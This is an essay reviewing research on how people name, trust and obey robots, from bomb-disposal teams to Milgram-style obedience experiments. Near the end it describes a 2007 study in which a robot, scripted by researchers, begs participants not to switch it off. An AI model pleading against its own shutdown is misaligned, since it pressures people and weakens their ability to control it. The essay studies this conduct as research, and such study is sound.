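The funeral may well have happened. Carpenter told Armstrong that some soldiers would say they had held a funeral for a robot, which is some evidence that such funerals took place. But it's hard to tell from a brief retelling whether a ceremony was solemn or a joke. In Ben's story, the sign was a prank on the operator, but Carpenter later told University of Washington Magazine about a soldier who put a sign reading "why me?" on his own wrecked robot. If this is the same incident, the prank became an expression of the operator's grief in the retelling.

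Some soldiers hated their robots. A Marine told González about one that kept accelerating for no reason and driving into ditches beside suspected bombs, until his team drove it over a bomb's pressure plate on purpose. Schroeder quotes a Reddit user complaining about a robot in almost the same words, so this is probably the same story. González also heard about a robot nicknamed Johnny 5, which had survived so many explosions that its team "tattooed" it with marker pens. When a bomb destroyed it, each of them supposedly took home a tattooed part, although the Marine who told him this introduced the ending with "story has it".

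Reporters had been collecting such stories for years. Armed Forces Journal's *Robots on the battlefield* (2007) mentions names, honorary promotions and "Purple Hearts"; the quotation marks suggest that the awards were unofficial. Joel Garreau's Washington Post report from the same year is probably the most influential account. According to Strange Horizons' summary of the Post's reporting, soldiers had nominated several robots for medals, and one ordnance company had promoted its robot to staff sergeant.

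New Atlas recounts another story from the Post, about a robot that Mark Tilden designed to clear mines by stepping on them. It was about five feet long and resembled a stick insect, and each time it lost a leg it was supposed to keep going on the rest. When it had one leg left and was hobbling towards another mine, an Army colonel ordered Tilden to stop the test and called it inhumane.

This is only an anecdote, but the colonel isn't described as having named the robot, worked with it or owed it his life. He seems to have been distressed by the sight of it struggling on. Tilden had expected appearance to matter more. He told The Independent (1996) that a minesweeping robot couldn't look cute, because people would get attached to it and stop sending it out. His robot looked like an insect, and the colonel still couldn't bear to watch. But nobody was in danger from those mines if the robot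 stopped, so we can't infer much about what an officer would do if the alternative were to send a soldier.

### Which comes first, the name or the attachment?

In Carpenter's interviews, a robot's name usually seems to result from how a team lives and works with it, rather than cause the attachment. Wade said he named only the robots "you get to work with". Jed had served on one team that named its robots and another that didn't, and he attributed the difference to the first team being bigger, younger and fonder of pranks. Carpenter lists similar influences in a later book, including the operator's age, time spent with a particular robot, loneliness, boredom and humour.

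The soldiers also had reasons to care for a robot whether or not it had a name. Wade kept Fido clean and its batteries charged because he knew that if something happened to the robot, he would have to face the bomb himself. Jed said he grew fonder of a robot as it did more of the work that could have killed or injured him.

The military may also have encouraged soldiers to see robots as colleagues. Carpenter describes a 2010 Army recruitment video in which a sergeant says his team has three men and introduces the robot as "our fourth member". Another soldier calls it "mini-Dean", after the soldier who drives it. Some recruits may have thought of the robot as a teammate before working with one, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of a name.

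A name could still strengthen an existing attachment by giving the team a character to joke about and making it more natural to talk to the machine. The online experiment by Schorn and colleagues with self-chosen names is consistent with this, but Carpenter's interviews can't show whether naming has this effect, because teams weren't randomly assigned to name their robots.

People also name machines they haven't shared danger with, such as robot vacuum cleaners. Sung, Guo, Grinter and Christensen (2007) studied Roomba owners, and Carpenter reports that just over two-thirds of the participants had named theirs. Many called it "he" or "she". A Roomba doesn't save lives, but like an EOD robot it moves around and needs someone to look after it. Jed thought a robot was different from a hammer or a wrench because he could see it moving "on its own or seemingly on its own", even though he knew that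 somebody was steering it.

But counting names is a poor way to measure attachment. A family might call its vacuum cleaner Rosie and throw it out without regret when the battery dies. Connor's team named every robot, mostly to keep their spirits up, so a robot's name is weak evidence of how much they cared about it.

González, an anthropologist, thinks none of this should surprise anyone. Melanesian islanders have long given their canoes humorous nicknames, and bus drivers in India and Guatemala name and decorate their vehicles. Throughout the twentieth century, British, German, French and Russian troops talked about their tanks, aircraft and ships as if they were people. Carpenter also calls the soldiers' feelings "very normal" in *The Professor of Robot Love*, from the Center for the Study of the Drone.

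The history makes it less likely that soldiers who name robots have lost sight of what the robots are, but it doesn't show that robots are just like tanks. Carpenter found that her interviewees used this sort of human language about robots but not about their other everyday tools. The history supports González's argument that the behaviour is old, but it would be weaker evidence that the behaviour is harmless, because a long tradition of naming ships doesn't show that affection for a ship never affects a captain's judgment.

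### Does attachment endanger missions?

The soldiers Carpenter interviewed said that the risk of losing a robot did not affect their decisions. Carpenter still shares the common worry that a soldier who is fond of a robot will hesitate to send it towards a bomb, and that a person will get hurt as a result. "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making," she told Armstrong.

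There are good reasons to doubt EOD personnel who say that attachment to a robot didn't affect their decisions. They take pride in staying calm, and several told Carpenter that they put their emotions aside until a job was over. Admitting that they hesitated over a robot would mean admitting that they put a colleague at risk. They also may not know what influenced a decision they made under pressure months or years earlier. Carpenter had no comparison group, so she couldn't check whether teams that were attached to their robot behaved differently from teams that weren't.

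The sample was also small and made up of volunteers, and Carpenter acknowledges that the results may not hold for other bomb-disposal personnel. The battlefield stories come mostly from American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. Soldiers in Ukraine, who use ground robots in a very different war, may treat them differently.

Still, what the soldiers said is believable, because somebody on the team has to go if the robot doesn't. Brady answered "yes and no" when Carpenter asked whether danger to a robot had ever affected his decisions. If he didn't know what would happen when somebody pulled on part of a bomb, he would send the robot, since losing it was much better than losing a person. But he didn't like losing a robot he had used for four months, because each one had its quirks and he would have to learn to handle a new one. Someone who saw Brady hold a robot back could easily mistake this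 practical concern for sentiment.

The way the teams divide their work also makes dangerous hesitation less likely. The operator drives, cleans and repairs the robot, and so probably has the most chance to grow attached to it. But the team leader makes the final decision, and usually has to put on the bomb suit if the robot stays in the truck. Marshall, a former team leader, told Carpenter that he loved the robot because it could spare him from wearing the suit, so his attachment gave him a reason to send it.

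If attachment puts anyone at risk, it may be after a robot gets stuck. Soldiers sometimes have to walk out and recover a robot that has lost its connection or become tangled in its own equipment, and a team might take a greater risk for one it likes. This is only a guess, and the one relevant anecdote is evidence against it. The Reddit user who told the funeral story also described a large robot that needed rescuing near a bomb on a bridge. According to Schroeder, the team sent a smaller robot, nicknamed Danny DeVito, to hook a rope to it, then pulled it back from a distance.

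Experiments offer some support for the worry, though only in imaginary situations. LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019) describes a study in which Sari Nijssen, Markus Paulus and colleagues asked participants whether they would put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a humanlike robot or an obviously mechanical robot, and some participants first read a story that gave the robot human qualities. People were more willing to sacrifice a robot than a human, but humanizing the robot in the story made them less willing to sacrifice it, according to *Caring About Robots* (2019).

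A second experiment compared stories in which the robot could act on its own initiative with stories in which it had feelings, and the feelings made the larger difference. Consistent with this, Gray and colleagues found that the more a character seems able to feel, the more reluctant people are to harm it. In *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, Mamak (2021) calls the results alarming because the law puts human life first and a person who hesitated to sacrifice a robot could be committing a crime.

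Bomb-disposal teams face a very different choice from Nijssen's participants, who read about a robot with feelings and a group of strangers. The teams know that their robot feels nothing and that the person at risk is a friend. Sending the robot towards the bomb is also normal procedure, so unlike the participants, they don't have to decide whether to sacrifice it. The experiments are better evidence about what might happen if armies bought robots that seemed to suffer. Nijssen's *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019) similarly warns that a human-looking robot can provoke feelings that conflict with its purpose of helping people.

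Wanting to save a robot is also different from wanting to depend on it. IO+'s *A 'sweet' robot?* reports that Nijssen's research suggests adults are more inclined to save a robot that looks human, but that the same appearance makes them distrust it when their own lives need saving.

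## Do people trust a machine more when it seems to have a mind?

People sometimes trust a machine more when it seems to have a mind, but the effect is inconsistent, and how well the machine works seems to matter more. The best-known evidence for the effect comes from a driving simulator study. Most of the evidence against it comes from studies of factory robots, in which humanlike cues have tended to leave trust unchanged or lower it slightly.

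*The Mind in the Machine* (2014), by Waytz, Heafner and Epley, explains why people might trust a machine more when it seems to have a mind. Trust here means confidence in the machine's competence, not in its good intentions. Most patients would have more faith in a diagnosis from a doctor who thinks carefully than from one who doesn't. Likewise, a car that seems able to think and sense its surroundings should seem a better driver than one that seems mindless. By the same argument, a military robot that seems able to plan should seem both more lethal and more sinister than one that only follows an operator's instructions.

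### Iris and the staged crash

Waytz and colleagues randomly assigned 100 people to one of three simulated cars. One group drove an ordinary car. The second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed when the driver pressed buttons on the wheel. An experimenter explained these features, suggested when to use them and described what was about to happen. The third group had the same self-driving car, but the researchers called it Iris, referred to it as female and gave it a recorded human voice that followed nearly the same script as the experimenter.

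Both self-driving groups therefore heard a person talking and got much the same information, but the voice seemed to be the car's own only in the Iris group. The experiment can't separate the effects of the voice, the name and the gender, but the voice is a strong candidate. A driver whose car seems to announce what is about to happen has some reason to think that it can see the road.

After about six minutes of driving, participants answered eight questions about trust, such as how confident they were that the car would drive the next course safely and how willing they were to give up control to it. Then they drove a second course along a rural highway, where another vehicle suddenly pulled out and hit them. The researchers had designed the crash to be unavoidable, though only one person, in the ordinary car, avoided it.

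The researchers reasoned that people who trusted their car would stay calmer in a crash. They measured how much each person's heart rate rose in the 20 seconds after the collision, compared with a baseline from earlier in the session. They also had 42 students watch videos of the participants and rate how startled they looked. These are the average scores, on scales where zero is roughly the average of all participants:

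| | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust on the questionnaire | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Overall trust | −0.52 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Blame for the car and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

Overall trust was higher for Iris than for the plain self-driving car (d = 0.48, close to a medium effect). On the questionnaire alone, the difference was smaller (d of about 0.3) and not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The difference in calmness was larger (d = 0.68).

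The overall score averages ten measures, the eight questions plus heart rate and startle. Judging from the group averages, heart rate and startle made up a fifth of the score but accounted for nearly half the gap between Iris and the plain car, so the result depends a good deal on whether calmness in a crash is a good measure of trust. Each group had only about 33 people, so Iris may well have raised stated trust by an amount too small for the experiment to detect.

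Calmness may not measure trust. A pleasant voice might soothe drivers without making them think any better of the car. Heart rate and startle were also only weakly correlated (0.28). People said they trusted the plain self-driving car far more than the ordinary one (d = 0.98), yet they were no calmer when it crashed. That comparison is hard to interpret, though, because people in the ordinary car were relying on their own driving.

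None of the trust measures recorded how often people let the car drive, so we can learn little about reliance from the experiment. The researchers did film the drivers, who looked away from the simulated road less than 3% of the time in both self-driving cars, so Iris didn't seem to make anyone careless. But two six-minute drives in an unfamiliar machine are probably too short for people to become complacent.

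### Was it the mind that made the difference?

Waytz and colleagues think that people trusted Iris more because they credited it with more of a mind. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how intelligent the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, foresee events and plan a route. The ordinary car averaged 2.63, the plain self-driving car 5.86 and Iris 7.30. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether a third measurement can statistically account for the link between a cause and its effect. They found that these ratings accounted for a link between the type of car and overall trust.

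This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the experimenters randomly assigned which car each participant got, but not how much of a mind the participant perceived in it. Participants answered questions about the car's mind and their trust in it in the same questionnaire, and someone who already trusted the car might have rated it as smarter for that reason.

The questions about the car's mind are also very close to questions about its driving. Someone who thought of Iris only as an excellent computer could have given it full marks for sensing its surroundings, anticipating events and planning a good route. None of the questions were about feeling pain or pleasure, the sort of capacity that Gray and colleagues call experience. The ratings may therefore show only that people trust a car more when they think it drives well.

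The analysis also treated the three cars as equal steps on one scale, with the ordinary car at 0, the plain self-driving car at 1 and Iris at 2, but the ratings rose by 3.23 points from the ordinary car to the self-driving one and by only 1.44 points from the self-driving one to Iris. Much of the statistical link could simply reflect that people see a self-driving car as smarter than a car that can't drive itself. A better test would compare two cars that seem equally skilled, only one of which seems to have thoughts or feelings of its own.

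### Less blame, when another driver is at fault

After the crash, participants rated how responsible the car, its designers and the company behind it were. They also rated how strongly they felt that, if the same accident happened in the real world, the car should be destroyed and its engineer and company punished. People blamed both self-driving cars more than the ordinary one, but blamed Iris less than the plain self-driving car (d = 0.44).

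Waytz and colleagues had predicted this because the other driver caused the crash. If a driver you trust gets hit by somebody else, you probably blame the other person. The researchers also expected that people would have given Iris more credit for avoiding the crash. Both predictions depend on people seeing Iris as a competent driver. They don't imply that people would forgive it for causing a crash, which the experiment didn't test. A carmaker would be unwise to conclude that a name and a voice will protect it from blame when its own software makes the mistake.

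The results also only partly fit the link that Gray and colleagues found between agency and punishment. As expected, the plain self-driving car, which could act for itself, got more blame than the ordinary car. But Iris, which seemed to have the most agency of the three, got less blame than the plain self-driving car. Blame evidently depends on who people think caused the accident as well as who they think was capable of acting.

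### Does trust survive mistakes?

After an error, people might forgive a humanlike machine because everyone makes mistakes, or they might be more disappointed because they expected more of it. *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust held up better when the adviser was more humanlike, which de Visser and colleagues call trust resilience, and the effect was stronger when people were more uncertain. When the advisers also tried to repair trust as a person might, the differences between them largely disappeared. An adviser's behaviour after an error may therefore matter more than its appearance.

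Resilient trust in a humanlike adviser can be harmful. If the advice is getting worse, people ought to trust it less, and those who don't are likely to over-rely on it. A manufacturer might be pleased that customers keep trusting the adviser, but the customers would be better off noticing the decline.

The finding did not hold up well in a later test. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, had 60 people guess the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. Participants guessed alone, saw the recommendation, rated their trust and then made a final choice. The recommendations were always correct at first and always wrong by the end. Trust fell somewhat differently across the advisers, but Hapsari and colleagues found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. Each participant dealt with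 all four advisers, which may have made it easier to judge them by their answers.

Experiments with factory robots have also failed to find that humanlike cues reduce the loss of trust after an error. In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (Roesler, 2023), 51 people solved the Tower of Hanoi with a Panda robot arm. Written instructions introduced the robot either as Paul, a colleague with humanlike characteristics, or as PR-5, a tool with technical specifications. After a run without errors, the robot pointed to the wrong place for a disk. Some participants saw a mistake that anyone might make, while others saw one that broke the game's basic rule against putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

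Average trust fell from about 85 to 64 out of 100, and the robot's perceived reliability fell from 94 to 66. Neither fall differed detectably between Paul and PR-5, or between types of mistake, but Roesler recruited fewer people than planned, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. Participants also didn't find the ordinary slip more understandable than the broken rule. As with Charlie, the introduction didn't make the robot seem more humanlike, so the experiment can't show whether people would forgive a robot that did seem to have a mind.

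People did feel they understood how Paul worked better than how PR-5 worked, by 3.02 to 2.59 on a four-point scale, even though only PR-5's description included technical specifications. Roesler calls this a "double-edged sword". If people use what they know about colleagues to fill gaps in what they know about a robot, they may feel sure of what it will do next and be wrong. The difference in scores was one of several comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

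An earlier experiment gave the robot a face as well as a name. In *The Effect of Anthropomorphism and Failure Comprehensibility on Human-Robot Trust*, Roesler and Onnasch (2020) had a one-armed industrial robot called Sawyer hand boxes of Lego bricks to 44 people, who used them to build mock circuit boards. For half the participants, the robot was a colleague named Tom with moving eyes on its screen. For the others, it was a tool, and the screen showed the manufacturer's logo. The robot appeared to check each box with a light, but two of the later boxes contained a brick of the wrong colour. The wrong brick was light grey instead of dark grey for some people and bright pink for others.

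After these errors, trust in Tom fell no less than trust in the plain robot. Over the whole session, people rated Tom as less reliable than the plain robot (74 versus 83 out of 100), although both moved in exactly the same way. They also tended to trust Tom less (72 versus 80), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). People behaved much the same with either robot. They took about as long to build and check the boards with each, which suggests that they didn't inspect Tom's bricks more carefully.

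Tom's eyes and name didn't make the robot seem more humanlike on either of Roesler and Onnasch's questionnaires. If the ratings are right, a humanlike cue can lower confidence in a machine without making people think it has a mind. Perhaps eyes on an industrial arm look like a gimmick and make people wonder what else about the robot is for show.

### The same face in a factory and a care home

Roesler, Onnasch and Hildebrandt (2021) likewise found that humanlike design can lower trust in an industrial robot and make it seem less reliable, perhaps because it looks less like a tool. Their experiment also changed the robot's appearance and its introduction together. Roesler suspects that appearance accounts for most of the drop in trust, since a robot called Paul, which had a humanlike introduction but no face, was trusted as much as one called PR-5.

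Not every factory study finds that humanlike design reduces trust. In *Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic Design on Trust in Industrial Robots*, 65 people worked with either a mechanical or a humanlike robot in a virtual assembly plant. Trust rose in both groups as they worked, with no significant difference between them. Working with the robot seems to have affected trust more than its looks did. Similarly, *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a Lund University doctoral thesis based on videos of machines, found that performance may affect trust more than humanlike looks or behaviour. Its participants also attributed broadly similar minds to the machines, whatever they looked like.

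The type of work may partly explain why the results vary. Biermann, Brauner and Ziefle (2020), in *How context and design shape human-robot trust and attributions*, surveyed 228 people in Germany. Each person read about robots in either a factory or a care setting and saw pictures of a humanlike design and a functional one. Neither setting nor design significantly affected trust on its own, but the combination did. People trusted the functional factory robot more than the humanlike one or either care robot.

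The survey also asked people to place each robot between pairs of opposites, such as warmhearted and coldhearted, on a scale where lower scores are more favourable:

| | Factory, humanlike | Factory, functional | Care, humanlike | Care, functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable or inoperable | 1.64 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.64 |
| Predictable or unpredictable | 1.93 | 1.57 | 1.84 | 1.98 |
| Warmhearted or coldhearted | 3.12 | 3.49 | 2.02 | 3.48 |

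People expected the functional robot to be more usable in the factory and the humanlike one to be more usable in care, by almost exactly the same margin. They found the humanlike factory robot prettier and more sociable than the functional one but trusted it less. A company that tests a new factory robot by asking people how much they like it could easily choose the wrong design.

These results are only weak evidence about real workplaces. The combination of setting and design accounted for about 2.4% of the variation in trust, and nearly half of the respondents had no experience with robots. They also judged pictures, and the laboratory studies with NAO suggest that first impressions can fade once people meet the robot. Biermann and colleagues suspect that the effect was small because nobody interacted with a robot, but real contact could just as well make it smaller.

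Humanlike behaviour may increase trust more when a robot's job is to talk to people. Ning, Jorge and colleagues (2026) had 40 people discuss a personal concern with a robot that used picture cards to prompt them. The robot behaved socially with some of them and more plainly with others. *Understanding The Development of Human Trust in Social Robots*, a thesis from Delft with the same design, separates cognitive trust, which concerns a robot's competence, from affective trust, which is closer to an emotional bond. Social behaviour raised both. Over repeated conversations, cognitive trust stayed level while affective trust gradually grew.

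A warm manner is arguably part of the job for a robot meant to get people to confide in it, because they are unlikely to do so if it seems uninterested. A factory arm can do its job without a warm manner. This difference may also explain why the 2021 meta-analysis found a medium average benefit from humanlike cues across many kinds of robot, while the factory studies mostly did not.

### When a cue informs and when it distracts

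Some humanlike cues are useful because they give people information. A worker who shares a bench with a robot arm needs to know where the arm will go next, and a pair of eyes on a screen can show this by looking there first. For *The potential of robot eyes as predictive cues in HRI* (2023), 39 people identified letters that appeared in different places on a screen. Just before each letter appeared, the screen showed arrows, photographed human eyes or simplified robot eyes pointing towards a location, which was correct in about 80% of trials. The robot eyes shifted people's attention fastest. People also rated a picture of a robot with such eyes as more competent.

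By contrast, the same paper cites Onnasch and Hildebrandt for the point that a robot's eyes can distract people from their work when they are only decorative and don't match its movements. People tend to follow a gaze, so they may keep checking the eyes even though they provide no useful information. In a factory, this could be dangerous. EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, notes that humanlike arm movements seem to help people respond faster and more accurately when they handle objects with a robot, but that a worker who misreads where a robot is about to move could collide with it.

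A cue also has to mean something to the people who see it. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (2025), Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch asked 42 people to predict which of six coloured squares a Sawyer arm would reach for. The robot's screen showed eyes, arrows or nothing, but nobody told participants that the eyes and arrows pointed to the target. People who saw the eyes looked at the correct square sooner than people with no cue, but they didn't make faster predictions or trust the robot more. The cues pointed the wrong way twice, and only 9 of the 28 people who had cues noticed. Trust rose after those errors, probably because most people missed them.

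Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch then ran the experiment twice more, with 42 new people each time, first explaining and demonstrating the cues. *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (2026) reports that people who saw the robot's eyes now predicted the target up to 0.9 seconds sooner than people with no cue in one experiment, and 0.7 seconds sooner in the other. The advantage disappeared after two misleading cues, and people began to watch the arm more closely. Part of the advantage returned later, when the cues were reliable again.

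Trust followed a similar course. These are the averages on a scale from 1 to 5, with the two experiments separated by a slash:

| | Before the misleading cues | Just after them | After more reliable cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 3.75 / 3.82 | 2.36 / 2.54 | 3.39 / 3.36 |
| Arrows | 4.14 / 3.96 | 3.18 / 3.14 | 3.93 / 3.93 |
| No cue | 3.75 / 3.64 | 3.89 / 3.79 | 3.96 / 3.64 |

The eyes didn't increase people's trust in the robot, even while they were helping people. After the errors, trust fell by about 1.3 points with the eyes and 0.9 with the arrows, the opposite of what trust resilience would predict. Each experiment had only 14 people per group, so this doesn't prove that misleading eyes reduce trust more than misleading arrows. The robot with no cue isn't a fair comparison because it never misled anyone.

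People didn't see the robot as significantly more able to plan or feel when it had eyes than when it had arrows. The eyes seem to have helped because they showed where the arm was going, and people could use that information without believing the robot had a mind.

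## Do people obey robots?

Many people will do what a robot tells them even when they have good reason to refuse, though in most experiments they obey a person in the same role more. Making the robot more humanlike doesn't reliably close the gap. Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratories, so it is hard to tell whether people are obeying the robot or the researchers who put it in charge.

### A robot in Milgram's experiment

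In the early 1960s, Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on obedience. He told volunteers they were helping with research on learning. Their job was to give another person an electric shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The other person was an actor and the shocks were fake. If a volunteer hesitated, an experimenter in a lab coat urged them to continue. According to Holistic News' *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*, over 60% of the volunteers pressed the last of the 30 switches, which supposedly delivered 450 volts.

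In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), a humanoid robot gave the orders in a Milgram experiment to 20 people, and a human professor gave them to another 20. The shortened procedure stopped at the tenth button, or 150 volts, the most that researchers may now use in such experiments. In each group, 18 of the 20 people pressed all ten buttons. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two who defied the professor stopped at buttons 7 and 9, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at button 8.

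This is good evidence that people will obey a robot in this situation, but weaker evidence that they obey it as readily as a professor. When 18 of 20 people obey, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so the robot could have much less authority than the professor without the experiment detecting it. A difference is also hard to detect when almost everyone obeys both. More people might have defied the robot if the experiment had continued further up Milgram's panel, where over a third of his volunteers eventually refused. The 90% figure also doesn't show that people have become more obedient since the 1960s, because Milgram asked his volunteers to press another 20 switches.

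Both groups were also told to continue. Without a third group under no such pressure, we can't tell how many people would have pressed ten buttons simply because that was the task.

### Eighty minutes of renaming files

In *Placing robots in positions of authority*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) tested obedience with prolonged, dull work, which is closer to what many workplaces ask of people than giving electric shocks. Participants at the University of Manitoba changed the extensions of computer files from .jpg to .png, in batches that grew from 10 files to 5,000. They had no moral reason to refuse, but they had good practical reasons to stop, since the work was tedious and the researchers had told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked.

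*Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), by two of the researchers, describes the procedure. The experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat for half of the participants and Nao, a 58-centimetre robot with a childlike voice, for the other half. Participants who tried to stop heard "Please continue. We need more data." If they insisted, they heard three more prompts, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." The prompts restarted the next time they tried to stop. The session ended when a participant still wanted to stop after the last prompt, or after 80 minutes.

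The actor got 86% of participants to continue to the end, and the robot got 46%. Both were called Jim, so the name can't explain the difference. Participants believed the robot had advanced artificial intelligence, but a hidden operator controlled its speech and gestures, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*.

People argued with the robot, offered it compromises and tried to persuade it. Some said afterwards that they had continued even though they thought it might be broken. This is a good reason not to treat compliance as a measure of trust. Someone who keeps renaming files for a machine they think is malfunctioning presumably has little faith in its judgment, and may just find it awkward to walk out.

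The Manitoba group later tested other machines. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) reports that about half of participants will keep going for a robot after saying they want to stop. Obedience was 38% for a disc-shaped robot and 50% for a computer server with lights and sound, compared with 46% for Nao. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body, or of whether people thought it was autonomous or remote-controlled. They suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people see in the robot. But obeying could also lead people to see authority in the robot, since someone who has just spent 80 minutes obeying a machine has a motive to decide that it had some.

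In Poland, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, repeated and extended this work with a humanoid robot. This time the gap was much smaller:

| | Obeyed the human | Obeyed the humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shocks, up to 150 volts | 90% | 90% |
| Renaming files, Manitoba | 86% | 46% |
| Tedious task, Poland | 75% | 63% |

People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot than for the human, according to Maj's university, SWPS. Counting how many people stay to the end misses this resistance. An employer who put a robot in charge might therefore find that most staff stayed at their desks but got less done.

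*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* reports two studies in which a robot also had less authority than a human. Participants did a visual search task, and when they asked to stop, a robot or human coach urged them several times to keep practising. They complied with robot coaches for up to 11 minutes, but for less time than with a human. The result was the same in the second study, whose participants came from an organization with a strict chain of command.

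### Does seeming like a person help?

Nao wasn't clearly better than a computer server at getting people to obey, which suggests that seeming human isn't why people obey robots. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* likewise found that a robot's human-likeness had only weak effects on compliance.

The right appearance for a robot may depend on what it asks people to do. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, showed 46 people videos of two robots making requests: TIAGo, which has a partly humanlike body, and Turtlebot, a small box on wheels. In a fire, 93% said they would follow TIAGo to the assembly point, and 79% said they would follow Turtlebot. But for two other requests, more people said they would obey Turtlebot. 38% would hand it their identity card, compared with 25% for TIAGo, and 88% would unplug another robot's internet cable for it, compared with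 66% for TIAGo.

In interviews, participants said that TIAGo's broad shoulders made it look like a policeman or a guide, which could help explain why they would follow it in a fire. Some thought Turtlebot was cute and harmless, which may have made it easier to give it an identity card. TIAGo is also much bigger than Turtlebot, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human-likeness. Participants had also seen the robots only on a screen, and were predicting how they would act in person.

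Weerawardhana and colleagues asked people why they would comply, rather than whether they trusted the robot. In their answers, people drew on the robot's design, the situation, things they had seen in the media, and details they had made up to explain what was going on. If the interviewers had asked only about trust, many participants might have agreed that they trusted the robot and left out these reasons.

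Being in the same room as a robot seems to affect compliance more than the robot's shape does. Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) had people move books around with a humanoid robot that was either physically present or on a live video feed. People greeted the robot and cooperated with it readily in both cases. When it was in the room, they kept a greater distance from it but were more likely to carry out an unusual request to throw books away. So presence may make little difference unless a request gives people a reason to hesitate.

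*The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, similarly found robots more persuasive in person than on a screen. In *The persuasive power of robot touch*, people showed more interest in a course that a robot recommended if it touched their hand while asking. People had little reason to refuse such a mild request, so this may be weak evidence about how they respond to orders.

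A robot might also seem more like a person if people believe it makes its own decisions. Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, with 33 people in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. Each participant imagined visiting a friend's home while the friend was away. The robot Pepper asked them to show identification, give the friend's cat food and water, play Sudoku and dance.

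The researchers told 16 people that Pepper was acting independently. They told the other 17 that somebody was controlling it, showed them the control room and had the operator come in to check the robot before each task. In fact an operator controlled Pepper in both groups.

Believing that the robot was autonomous made no significant difference to whether people did what it asked. Thirteen of the 16 people who thought it was autonomous showed their identification, compared with 12 of the 17 who knew about the operator. For dancing, the figures were 7 of 16 and 8 of 17. The water request was more troubling because one of the two bottles contained red liquid and the other was labelled "diluted cleaning solution". If people showed Pepper the cleaning solution, it approved. Across both groups, 24 of the 33 filled the bowl, but we can't tell from this how many used the cleaning solution, or whether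 they would have done so with a real cat in the house.

With groups this small, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant. People who thought Pepper was autonomous rated it as more sincere (6.36 versus 5.16), but the other three trust ratings didn't differ significantly. This group also rated themselves as less conscientious on average than the other group did, which could have hidden a small effect on compliance.

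### The robot as boss or assistant

People may take suggestions more readily from a robot that isn't in charge. Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat of the University of Toronto had 32 people do memory tasks and puzzles with the robot Pepper. Participants gave an answer, heard the robot's suggestion and then gave a final answer. For half of them, Pepper was the experimenter and welcomed them into a room with no human in it. For the others, Saunderson ran the session and introduced Pepper as a helper.

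A robot presented as a helper was more persuasive than one presented as being in charge, the opposite of what Saunderson and Nejat expected. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, the helper persuaded people about 60% of the time, while the robot in charge persuaded women about 45% of the time and men about 25%. The difference between men and women is uncertain because dividing 32 people by both role and gender leaves very few in each group.

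Saunderson's explanation is that an authority needs legitimacy. People have to feel that they share its goals and trust it to help achieve them, and participants had no history with Pepper to base this on. In the University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, he also distinguishes formal authority, which comes with a role such as boss or teacher, from real authority, which comes from controlling decisions about matters such as rewards and punishments. A company can give a robot either kind, but employees won't necessarily see it as legitimate.

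People may also have taken the helper's suggestions more seriously because a human researcher, Saunderson, was visibly present and had vouched for it, while the robot in charge had no such support. Separating the effect of the robot's role from that of the human's presence would have required sessions with a human present and the robot in charge, or with the robot as a helper and no human around.

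The experiment also measured persuasion rather than obedience. Participants had no strong reason to refuse Pepper's hints, and people can easily accept a hint from an assistant without feeling that they have followed an order. A friendly robot might be better at changing someone's answer to a puzzle but worse at keeping them in a chair for 80 minutes.

### Pleas from the robot

A robot without authority can still get people to comply by appealing to their sympathy. Researchers have tested this by having robots ask people not to switch them off.

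In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played the puzzle game Mastermind with iCat, a small robot with an expressive face. It gave either good or poor suggestions and was either polite or pushy. The researchers had warned participants that switching the robot off would permanently erase its memory and personality. After eight minutes, the experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch the robot off, and it immediately began to beg. Its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

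All 38 participants whose results counted switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds when it was polite and intelligent, meaning it made good suggestions, and 17.7 seconds when it was polite but made poor ones. With a pushy robot, they took 15.3 seconds if its suggestions were good and 11.8 seconds if they were poor.

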